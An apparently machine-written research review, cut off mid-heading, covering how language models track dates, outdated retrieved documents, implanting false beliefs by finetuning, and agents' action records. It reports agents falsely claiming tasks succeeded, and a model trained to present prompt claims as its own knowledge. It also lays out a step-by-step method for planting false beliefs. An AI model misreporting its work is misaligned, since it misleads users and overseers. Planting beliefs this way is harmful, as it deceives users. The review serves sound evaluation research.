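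In 13 base models, the implied year was close to the training cutoff, the date when a model's training data end. It matched the cutoff year in four models, was one or two years early in eight and was a year late in one. The average error was about 10 months. An earlier method, which estimates the cutoff from how well a model predicts text from different dates, was off by 2.7 years on average.

OLMo 2 1B gave a consistent year only after *supervised finetuning*, which is further training on example conversations. The base version's answers averaged 2011 and varied widely between prompts, while the finetuned version answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to the years in the example conversations, the stated year became 2223.

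### A direction for the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then looked for the source of the implied year in the activations of OLMo 2 7B. They trained a search to find a single direction *w*, of length 1, that carries the year from one prompt to another. If *x* is the activation at the year in "In 1960, there" and *s* is the activation at the year in "In 2040, there", the test replaces *x* with

x′ = x + ((s − x) · w)w

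This copies only the part of *s* that lies along *w*. For example, with *x* = (1, 4), *s* = (3, 1) and *w* = (1, 0), the result is (3, 4). The test succeeds if the model now continues the 1960 sentence in the tense that suits 2040.

The search found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year. It found none in a copy of the model with random weights. Randomly chosen directions didn't work either, nor did copying from a phrase without a year, such as "In summary there".

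The direction represents the year mentioned in the prompt, not today's date. In early layers, even when the researchers copied from four-digit numbers that weren't years, the tense changed as expected more than 90% of the time. The model's "now" seems to lie in how it converts a year to a tense, with years before roughly 2023 treated as past and later years as future.

The stated year had no comparable location. The researchers disabled parts of the model one after another while it answered questions such as "What is the current year?" and "What is the date today?" The tokens and layers that mattered changed with the wording of the question, and the most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

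### Telling a model the date

Developers often put the current date in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this with every year from 1900 to 2250 and counted how often each measure exactly matched that year.

| Model | Stated year matches | Implied year matches |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, finetuned with a year in its system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |
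| OLMo 2 1B, finetuned without one | 50.7% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

The implied year of OLMo 2 1B hardly moved, even allowing for how strict an exact match is. It stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

The likely reason is that the model learns the two in different ways. To state the year, it only has to repeat a number from its instructions, and finetuning with such instructions teaches it to do that. It learns the link between years and tenses from very many sentences in pretraining, and one line in a prompt doesn't change that link. The researchers counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo 2's training data. The counts implied 2020 for the first stage of pretraining and 2024 for the second, and the two OLMo 2 models shifted from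 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024.

Editing the weights of OLMo 2 1B separated the two years just as clearly. Editing the link between years and tenses brought the implied year within six years of the target in all eight attempts, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. Editing the stated year changed it to the target every time, but the implied year stayed between 2020 and 2023.

The table also shows that this varies between models. The largest Qwen model matched its tenses to the given year more than half the time. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since Qwen 3.5 9B did much worse than the smaller Gemma 3 4B, which matched its tenses to the year 39.9% of the time.

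### Plans that fall due after the cutoff

Nobody in that study asked about planned events, but the results suggest a problem with them. Suppose that a council announced in autumn 2023 that it would close a bridge in May 2025. A model whose training data end in December 2023 has read about the closure only as something that *will* happen. If a user asks about it in 2026, the model can go wrong in two ways:

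- It writes that the bridge will close in May 2025. This fits the implied year, and the model could make this mistake even if it correctly states that the year is 2026.
- It notices that the date has passed and writes that the bridge closed. This treats a plan as if it were a record of what happened.

A good answer would be "The bridge was due to close in May 2025, but I don't know whether it did." The model has to use today's date to put the plan in the past tense without treating the closure as something that happened. A model that reasons in writing can compare the dates explicitly, so the risk of reporting the planned closure as fact is probably greatest when it mentions the closure in passing.

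The Tokyo Olympics show why the second error matters. The organisers scheduled them for 2020, but the pandemic delayed them until 2021. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) uses this delay to test whether a model can set aside what happened and return to the plan. The prompt tells the model that its knowledge ends in 2018 and asks when the Tokyo Olympics will take place, so the model should answer 2020.

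GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B adopted the earlier date on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly about something that had changed, such as who is president. They did so on only 19.2% of questions like the Olympic one, where the model has to ignore a later event that the question doesn't mention. Reasoning models did much better on these questions, with DeepSeek-R1 succeeding on 70–72% and OpenAI's o3 on 48–53%. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts built around recalling relevant knowledge also helped, most of all on this kind of question.

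### Knowing of a change but answering from before it

Even when a model has learned that something changed, it may still give the old answer. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, studied this with people who hold a position, such as heads of state and chief executives. They looked for cases that met two conditions:

P(old holder | question) > P(new holder | question)

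P(new holder | question with a date) ≫ P(old holder | question with a date)

The second condition shows that the model has learned about the new holder. Among the transitions where four small base models could produce the newer name, 4% to 10% met both conditions. In 61% to 81% of those cases, putting a short date such as "In 2024:" before the question made the newer name the more likely answer.

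Hossain and colleagues also copied the activation at the last token from the dated question into the undated one. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 72% to 85% of cases. They conclude that the preference for the old answer is localised in the upper layers. But the best layers were 23 of 28 in the Qwen models, 30 of 32 in Mistral and 31 of 32 in Llama. At those layers the vector may already contain the new name, as Prakash and colleagues found for the drinks in their stories. If so, the patch just copies the answer across and gives little evidence of where the preference arises.

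*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested the same behaviour on a single large reform, using much newer models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34 and abolished its districts. Bình Dương province, for example, became part of Ho Chi Minh City. The National Assembly had adopted the new map of provinces on 12 June, so training data that ended between those dates would describe the reform only as a plan.

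The researchers asked 67 models which province various old wards are in. They counted a model as having knowledge of the reform if it was right at least half the time when the question mentioned the reform. At least 20 models passed. Without a hint, 14 of those 20 answered with only the new province for at most 11% of old addresses. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this share to as much as 100%, although two Claude models gained fewer than 20 percentage points.

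When the researchers left the old province's name out of the old addresses, so that the models could not copy it from there, 19 of the 20 models still named the new province alone no more than 11% of the time.

A better objection is that a question about a ward in an abolished district may be a question about the old map, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards by their new names, without a district. When the new name had also existed before the reform, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province 82% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new one first in 85–93% of their answers. The Claude models therefore seem to have taken the old addresses as questions about the old map, which is defensible, but that doesn't explain DeepSeek's answers.

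It also mattered where the date appeared. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. An "as of" date in the question worked better for nearly every model, and when the models also reasoned first, seven of eight never gave only the old province. This looks much like the gap between the stated and the implied year, since a model can have the right date in its instructions and still answer as if it were earlier. But the two dates also differ in meaning, because "today is" gives the time of the conversation, while "as of" gives the time the question is about.

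A date in the question can also cause new errors. Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 began to assign new provinces to wards that the reform had left in their old ones, and their accuracy on these wards fell by 18 to 21 points. The date seems to have acted as a cue that something had changed.

### An outdated passage beside a current one

Many systems search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt, a method called *retrieval-augmented generation*. A search for the bridge closure can easily return both notices. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when an outdated passage appears beside a current one. Its questions were based on facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Each passage carried the date of its last change, and the prompt included the current date and an instruction to prefer the most recent information.

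The score in the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so admitting uncertainty counts as zero.

| Passages in the prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, with two irrelevant ones | 88.7 | 84.5 | 73.1 |
| Current first, then outdated | 83.9 | 55.6 | 7.8 |
| Outdated first, then current | 61.0 | 44.6 | 61.5 |

One outdated passage hurt performance more than two irrelevant ones, as expected, since it contains a plausible answer to the question. Order also mattered. Llama 3.1 70B did much better with the current passage first, while Qwen2.5 7B did far better with it last. The passages were dated in both cases, so the models were using position in the prompt instead of the dates to judge which passage was written later.

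Position may matter so much because of how models find facts in a prompt. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) reports that models locate a fact by its order of mention, regardless of its content, and that the first fact is the easiest to retrieve. This would fit the Llama results but not the Qwen results. Sorting the passages by date would help one of these models and badly hurt the other.

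Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models whether each passage was up to date. When Llama 3.1 70B judged both passages correctly, it answered 93% of the questions correctly and 4% wrongly. When it recognised the old passage as outdated but not the new one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong.

These models date from 2024. Phan and Nguyen repeated the experiment with old and new passages about the Vietnamese reform. Seven small models with no knowledge of the reform gave outdated answers 14% to 30% of the time, and dating each passage lowered that rate by at most 4 percentage points. Five models with knowledge of it, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, gave outdated answers at most 5% of the time. This difference may come from their knowledge of the reform or from better reading comprehension, since they also differ from the small models in size or developer.

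### Reading the wrong date

A document can carry several dates, and only some of them are relevant to the question. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026) gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page. In one example, the August 2024 version lists the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version lists him with the Boston Bruins. The question is which team Harris plays for on 16 July 2025.

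The prompt also included a *collection date* for each version, the day somebody downloaded it. This date is irrelevant to the answer, because downloading an old page doesn't update it. The researchers assigned 16 July to one version and 17 July to the other, then swapped the dates.

| | Version from August 2024 | Version from July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
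| First assignment | Collected 17 July 2025 | Collected 16 July 2025 |
| Swapped | Collected 16 July 2025 | Collected 17 July 2025 |

Across 595 pages, the swap lowered the accuracy of five open-weight models by 38 to 51 percentage points. Qwen2.5 72B fell from 77% to 28%. The models tended to choose the version whose collection date matched the date in the question, even though the prompt also gave both versions' true dates. Instructing them not to choose by collection date made little difference. Accuracy fell by more than 90 points when the companies and people were invented, so the models weren't relying on remembered answers.

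Reasoning reduced the penalty for Qwen 3.5 35B from 30 points to 11, and the swap had only small effects on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 when they read the Wikipedia pages. Adding more dates to a prompt can evidently hurt the performance of weaker models.

### When the old document was right

An outdated document can mislead a model even when nothing in the prompt contradicts it. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law or software documentation had changed. Adding an outdated document to the prompt, with no instruction to trust it, turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones.

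In a test of 50 of these changes, moving only the question's date from before the change to after it, while keeping the old document the same, had little effect on the answers. But when the prompt also included the date the old rule stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Copying the activation at the question's date from one prompt to the other shifted the preferred answer toward the one that fit the copied date, so the models were using that date.

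The date alone had a weak effect, which is partly reasonable. A date doesn't show that somebody has replaced a rule, just as a reader who has only the March notice can't learn of the cancellation from a calendar. The models might have remembered the newer rule from training, but the passing of time alone gave them no reason to reject the old one.

Preferring the newest document doesn't always work either. In *VersionRAG*, Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst (2025) wrote 100 questions about software documentation, many about a particular version. If a programmer asks how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of Node.js, a later page that marks it as obsolete gives the wrong answer. Ordinary retrieval produced correct answers to 58% of the questions. A system that recorded each passage's version and the changes between versions reached 90%.

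Sometimes no single document contains the answer, because each later one changes only part of an earlier one. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work by Prior and colleagues in which language models applied written amendments to the text of a law. The models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments. A model would face the same task if a council moved a closure to June, then shortened it, then exempted buses.

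### When the model learned it

Models also retain traces of the order in which they were trained on documents. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) finetuned Llama 3.2 1B on facts about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another, so they knew the order. They also replaced each name with an invented alias so that the model couldn't recognise anybody from pretraining.

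They then asked the finished model about each alias with a question it hadn't seen in finetuning, such as "What does [alias] mean?", and averaged the activations for each of the six groups. They computed a difference vector between the first and last groups. The six averages lined up along this vector in the order of training.

Defining the direction from the first and last groups guarantees that those two are separated, but not that the other four fall in order between them. A direction computed from only the fifth and sixth groups also put all six in order, though directions computed from the earliest neighbouring groups put some of them out of order. A linear probe distinguished first-group aliases from last-group ones with over 90% accuracy, including aliases it hadn't been trained on.

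The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations:

- The probes did no better than guessing when the model had trained on all the groups mixed together from the start, when it had not been through any finetuning, and when the labels were random.
- Recently learned aliases might just produce larger activations or more confident answers. The researchers selected examples so that the two groups matched on six statistics of the activations, and separately on seven statistics of the output. At most token positions, the probes did about as well as probes trained on equally small random samples.

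The direction mostly reflects when the model *last* trained on something. When the researchers trained the model on one of the earlier groups again, that group moved to the recent end. But "recency" describes the direction only approximately. The amount of training also matters, since tripling it for one group pushed that group further toward the recent end. And 30 more rounds of training on all the groups together reduced the probe's accuracy only to about 63%, although by then the model had seen every group equally recently.

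It isn't how recent the facts are, because the six groups contained similar facts about people from many centuries. The model could learn about a modern actor in the first stage and about somebody born in the first century BC in the last. Similarly, if a developer trained a model on the April cancellation of the bridge closure and later on an archive that included the March notice, the closure would probably look more recent than its cancellation.

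It is also unclear whether models use this information in ordinary answers. After finetuning on the question "Which training stage is this alias from?", a model trained in two stages answered correctly for about 80% of new aliases, so the information is available to it. But the experiments gave each person one consistent set of facts, so they didn't test what a model does when the text in one training stage states that the bridge will close and the text in another states that it won't.

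## Beliefs learned from invented documents

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed protections for abortion from the state constitution. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) took a language model that had already learned this result and trained it on thousands of invented documents in which the amendment passed by 52% to 48%. The model then answered that the amendment had passed, even when the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false.

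In this research, a model "believes" a claim if it treats the claim the way it treats facts from its ordinary training. The experiments don't settle whether models have beliefs in the human sense.

### Why training differs from reading

Suppose a memo headed "Invented example" reports that the council closed the bridge on 1 May. A model with this memo in its prompt can use the heading to answer that the closure is made up. The memo doesn't change the model's weights, so it has no effect on the next conversation.

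Training on the memo adjusts the weights to raise the log probability of its text, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Making "closed" more likely after "On 1 May the council" raises this sum whether or not the council closed anything. The heading is also text to predict, and its presence doesn't exclude the rest of the memo from the calculation. When somebody later asks about the bridge, the heading is not in the prompt, but the changed weights remain. A model could still learn to repeat the claim only after the words "Invented example", so experiments are needed to determine whether a warning prevents it from learning the claim as fact.

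### Synthetic document finetuning

The method that Slocum and colleagues used, *synthetic document finetuning*, is further training on invented documents that treat a chosen claim as true. They adapted it from earlier work at the AI company Anthropic:

1. Write several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with causes and consequences. For Kansas, these include a high turnout in rural counties and an immediate ban on abortion after six weeks.
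2. Have a language model list types of document, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type and write them in full. They average about 500 tokens.
3. Have a language model criticise and revise each document, so that it states the claim clearly and doesn't contradict it.
4. Put a short marker before each document, and leave the marker out of the sum that training tries to raise. Mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.
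5. Train a finished chat model, here Llama 3.3 70B, to predict all these texts.

Beliefs usually appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The documents' consistency and directness mattered more than their realism, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions about the claim, but much less well when the model had to apply the claim to something else.

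### Three measures of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in four categories:

| Category | Example of an implanted claim | What the model knew before |
|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. | Nothing about the event |
| Before the cutoff | Kansas voters approved the amendment. | The real outcome |
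| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. | Enough to find the error on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. | Basic science that contradicts it |

They compared the method with the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another.

*Belief depth* is how closely an implanted claim resembles genuine knowledge, and the study measures it in three ways. The first is *generality*, whether the model uses the claim when the task doesn't mention it. For example, a model trained to believe that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F was asked to write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both did well on such tasks,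 though less well with egregious claims, and AlphaEdit did poorly.

*Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes models that stated an implanted fact correctly when asked but ignored it in the tasks where it was supposed to matter. Writing documents closer to the task helped. For example, a document meant to influence how a model edits a program written in TypeScript should discuss TypeScript and not just programming in general.

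The second measure is *robustness*. The researchers told models to answer from first principles, asked them to find errors in text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. The model given the Kansas prompt said that voters had defeated the amendment as soon as the researchers told it to say what it actually believed. Models trained on documents usually kept the claim unless it was egregious. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text.

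When Qwen3 32B reasoned for longer about implanted claims, it changed its position in at most 10% of cases. Strong evidence in the prompt did weaken implanted beliefs, particularly when it appeared to come from a web search. False search results had a comparable effect on the unmodified model, so the effect shows how much models rely on search results rather than how shallow the implanted beliefs are.

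The third measure is *internal representation*. A truth probe trained on general knowledge mostly classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false, whether the claim was implanted by prompting or by synthetic documents. The probe therefore did not distinguish beliefs that survived a challenge from prompted claims that often didn't. This fits earlier evidence that truth directions respond to context and sometimes to the role a model is playing.

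In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained the model on. Recent training leaves its own trace, so they included the true claims to stop a probe from succeeding just by detecting that trace. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested them on the remaining one. The probes still identified most of the falsehoods, but they missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five before it.

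When the researchers broke one such probe down into simpler features, a feature that counted against truth responded to "what if" questions, such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon. The model may therefore represent implanted falsehoods partly as suppositions. The evidence is thin, because this was only the fourteenth strongest feature and it may respond to strange physics more than to suppositions. The probe also seemed to use words expressing surprise, which were far more common in the invented documents than in ordinary web pages.

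### Documents that carry a warning

The researchers had the original Llama 3.3 70B rate 40 of the invented documents. It rated those on most subjects as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents labelled synthetic at the top. Training on the invented documents still changed its beliefs. The trained models rated documents on their own subject as more realistic than the original model had, and for the Kansas vote, as more realistic than real web pages.

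Slocum and colleagues then put a warning on every document. A short version said that somebody had put the document into the training data to make models believe something false. A longer one also identified the false parts. Both weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Training a model beforehand on descriptions of synthetic document finetuning didn't protect it either.

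Instructing the model to pretend did prevent it from adopting the false beliefs. The researchers trained a model on invented conversations, each beginning with the false account, a statement that it was false and an instruction to act as if it were true. Without that opening, the trained model no longer gave the false answers. Placing the same kind of instruction above ordinary documents weakened the beliefs but did not always prevent them.

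The researchers suggest that the changes went into a part of the model that handles role-play. A simpler explanation is that the opening already made the false answers easy to predict, so training had less to change. But this can't be the full explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false account, and the model still learned the plausible claims.

### One model for any claim

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that believes whatever claim appears between "facts" tags in its prompt. They wrote documents about thousands of false claims and trained Qwen3 8B to predict each document when its claim appeared earlier in the tags. They also included true claims, so that the model would not learn to treat the tags as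 a sign of falsehood, and ordinary requests with empty tags or no tags.

The test uses claims that the model never saw in training. For example, a tag contains the claim that Tom Hanks retired in February 2026 to run a pottery business, and a user asks about his upcoming films. The model passes if it answers that he has none because he has retired, and presents this as its own knowledge. If the model mentions the tag or the prompt, even in its reasoning, the answer doesn't count towards the *belief rate*.

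On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 claims. It then rose by roughly 0.1 with each tenfold increase in claims, reaching 0.86 after 10,000. An appendix gives lower rates for answers that never cite the prompt, 0.54 after 100 claims and 0.76 after 4,000, so the main figures may include some answers that cite it. The test claims also came from the same generator as the training claims. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 0.16 to 0.6 over the same range.

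Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 others, each trained in the usual way on documents about one claim. For most categories, the tag model used the claim nearly as often as the others did when it had to work out consequences or make estimates. It did worse on practical tasks, where it cited the prompt more, and on questions that assumed the real fact. It also abandoned the claim more often when a user insisted that it was wrong.

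The results were good except for events after the cutoff, even though these had been among the easiest to implant in the study by Slocum and colleagues. The model had no memory of these events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. It was right about where the information came from, but this counts as a failure of belief.

### Looking for signs of disbelief

A model might repeat a claim while internally representing it as false. To check for this, Sutradhar and Roger used a *Jacobian lens*, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words they make the model more likely to produce later. At each position and layer, they counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false", "mistaken" or their Chinese equivalents. The table shows the average count just after the model has read a claim.

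| Model | Claim it read | Falsity words |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one claim | Other false claims | 0.324 |
| Tag model | False, in the tag | 0.013 |
| Tag model | True, in the tag | 0.010 |

The tag model therefore shows almost no sign of disbelief, but that may not mean it believes the claim. Training also reduced the count of falsity words for false statements in the prompt outside the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so the model may have become less likely to check statements in its prompt. The tag model kept the claim through two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, and it kept claims with fewer falsity words no more often than the rest.

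### Real and invented things

Documents about an event that never happened also mention people, institutes and places that don't exist. To see whether this damages a model's general sense of what is real, Sutradhar and Roger adapted a test by Nutter and colleagues. The model continues a text such as "Is orrenite real or fictional? It is", and the score compares two possible next words:

p = P(real) / (P(real) + P(fictional))

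If "real" has a probability of 0.3 and "fictional" 0.1, then p is 0.75. The researchers matched 24 invented things with real ones of the same type. For example, they matched orrenite, an invented mineral, with olivine. *Reality separation* is the average p for the real things minus the average p for the invented ones.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
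| Trained on documents about one claim (average of 25) | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Tag model | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

All the models still recognised real things. The models trained on one claim had become much more likely to accept an unfamiliar name as real, probably because their documents were full of such names. The tag model had changed less. With famous fictional things, such as Hogwarts, separation stayed above 0.92 for every model. Implanting one false event can therefore make a model more likely to accept unfamiliar names unrelated to that event, even if it still distinguishes famous fictional things from real ones.

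### Belief or compliance

A model that acts on a claim may only be pretending to believe it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, describes telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to believe a false claim about honey spoiling. The model scored 100% on four measures of belief from the earlier work at Anthropic, so those measures can't show that a model believes a claim.

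When a model acts on a claim, this is better evidence of belief if a model that was only complying would have acted differently. One test is to tell the model to question what it has learned. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, a model told to pretend did well on plain questions but much worse after such an instruction. However, the honey model still scored nearly 100% with two prompt additions meant to expose pretence, so the result seems to depend on the wording.

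Another way to tell belief from pretence is to make the claim dangerous. Models are trained not to cause harm, so a model that is only pretending should stop when somebody could get hurt. For subtle claims and events before the cutoff, Slocum and colleagues found that the pretending model followed the false claim much less often than the model trained on documents. This is some of their best evidence for belief, but the test can fail. The essay describes DeepSeek R1 complying with harmful requests even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that the setting was fictional. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also points out that researchers have to check an implanted belief with much the same methods as any other belief, so knowing what they trained into a model doesn't tell them what it believes.

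The problem gets worse when researchers train against the measure. Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning that rewarded the tag model for acting on the claim without mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate, but they warn that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. In one failed run, the model nearly stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 1.0. The gap between acting on a claim and doing so without citing the prompt can be large. Without the reinforcement learning, a larger model, Qwen3.6 27B, acted on about 90% of the claims, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

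The evidence for belief is strongest for plausible claims that a model learned from documents, because the model answers without an instruction and several different tests give consistent results. The evidence is weaker for the tag model, whose false answers depend on the tag. In the version that Sutradhar and Roger chose, removing the tag returned belief to the level of the untrained model. The tag model's behavior resembles reasoning from a supposition and then returning to the facts, except that the model states the supposition as fact.

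## Planned, completed and cancelled actions in an agent's record

An *agent* here is a language model that acts through tools such as a calendar or a booking system. A reader who misses the cancellation of the bridge closure has a false belief, but when an agent misses it, a crew may turn up to close a bridge that should stay open.

An agent has to track the same stages of an event that a reader does, and it also has to determine what counts as evidence that its own actions worked. Suppose the council asks an agent to book a crew to put up diversion signs on 1 May.

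| Status | Evidence | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | The booking is on the agent's to-do list. | Reporting that a crew is coming |
| Attempted | The agent sent a request to the booking system. | Treating the request as a booking |
| Confirmed | The booking system returned a reference number. | Booking a second crew |
| Cancelled | The council withdrew its request before the agent booked anyone. | Booking a crew because the old request is still in the history |
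| Undone | The agent made the booking and then withdrew it. | Relying on the old reference number |

An agent acts on systems called its *environment*, and the message that comes back after an action is a *receipt*. A receipt shows that an action took effect, but not that it was the right action. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,350 runs of a test in which agents look up values and enter them in a grid. The agents declared the task finished in 1,074 runs. In 393 of these, the grid contained a wrong value whose entry a receipt had confirmed.

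### Claims of success that the environment contradicts

A *false success* is an agent's report that a task is complete when the environment shows that it is not. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that it has processed a $686 refund, but the airline's database contains no refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured how often this happens in two existing benchmarks.

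The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. After each conversation, a program checks whether the final state of the environment matches the one the task requires. Advani sorted the failed runs by the agent's last message. Advani classed messages like "your refund has been processed" as false successes, messages like "I'm unable to process this" as honest failures, and messages that fitted both descriptions or neither as ambiguous. Human judgement agreed with 91.5% of the 200 labels checked.

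In the second benchmark, AppWorld, coding agents run errands in simulated apps for email, payments and shopping. They finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, so nobody has to interpret their wording.

| Setting | Failed runs | False successes among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% |
| Telecoms | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld | 1,879 | 76% |

These figures are shares of failed runs, and false successes made up only about 6% of all 9,876 runs in tau2-bench. The AppWorld figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o, and it excludes runs that ended without a status and agent designs that never wrote "fail".

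In tau2-bench, the share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with two Claude models at 30–35%. The Qwen model reasons before it answers, but in these runs its reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked and no check of whether it had.

Some of the false successes in tau2-bench may contain no false statement. If an agent refunds the wrong amount and then accurately reports the refund, it has failed the task, and the method would count its report as a false success. The customer is still misled about whether the problem is solved, but the agent is wrong about what the task required, not about whether it issued the refund.

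The rate for telecoms may be low because the simulated customer can check the result independently in that setting. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the settings works this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

### Why judges that read transcripts miss it

Developers often ask another language model to read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded. Advani gave five such judges a mixture of real and false successes from tau2-bench. No judge reached an AUROC above 0.65 with any prompt (guessing gives 0.5). Adding the full task specification did not help.

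A comparison between false successes and honest failures suggests why. Both kinds of run had failed, so a perfect judge would rate them alike and score 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning they usually rated the false success as more likely to be complete. They were evidently relying on the agent's confident wording.

A score near 0.5 on AppWorld is no evidence of a bad judge, although Advani counts the judges' maximum of 0.54 as a further failure. That test also compared false successes with honest failures while asking whether the agent had completed its task, so a perfect judge would answer "no" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are stronger evidence of a problem, since they show the same preference for false successes.

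A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a team used it to choose 10% of runs for human review, it would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse. It also uses only the transcript, so it can't confirm what happened.

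Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, check the environment directly. They save its contents before and after a run and compute the differences:

added = after \ before

deleted = before \ after

Here "\" means "leaving out anything also in". A third list contains items that are in both versions but have changed. The run passes only if these lists contain every change the task calls for and no others, apart from exceptions such as timestamps. If an agent should delete one calendar event but deletes two, a program that checked only for the required deletion would miss the extra one. The best of nine models, DeepSeek V3.2, passed 76% of the 224 tasks. This method requires someone to write down the expected changes beforehand, which rarely happens in ordinary use.

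### Acting on a plan at the right time

Psychologists call remembering to do something later *prospective memory*. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests it over 80 steps spanning seven simulated days. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, chooses one of three everyday activities, and selects any planned tasks that are now due from a menu that also contains decoys.

Some tasks are due at a set time, such as taking asthma medication at 21:00. Others depend on a cue, which may appear in the scene or in one of 11 hidden channels, such as the clock, email and an appointment portal. The agent sees a channel only if it decides to check it.

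The score is F1, as in the tests of event factuality, here calculated from the due tasks that the agent selected (TP), the wrong selections (FP) and the due tasks that it missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

If three tasks are due and the agent selects two of them and a decoy, the score is 4 / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.67.

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. The setup with the highest average score, 65.1%, let the agent turn periodic reminders on or off. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% with it. When reminders came automatically every 30 minutes, agents made many more wrong selections, and the average fell to 57.8%.

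During the week, eleven messages change an existing plan. Six reschedule a task, three replace part of it and two cancel it. In one example, the agent is told to collect a filter when the hardware counter clears, but is later told to wait for a text instead. If it still goes when the counter clears, it commits an *update violation*, which means acting on an outdated version of the plan.

Averaged over the models, the best setup completed 47.2% of the updated tasks on time. In one run, Qwen3-32B checked the clock at 11:00, when a rescheduled task came due, but selected only a routine medication due at the same step.

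PM-Bench is weaker evidence about cancellation. Its success rate counts tasks completed on time, so it leaves out cancelled tasks and covers only the nine that were rescheduled or changed. Two cancellations in a week are also too few to measure how often agents act on cancelled plans.

### Recording each intention separately

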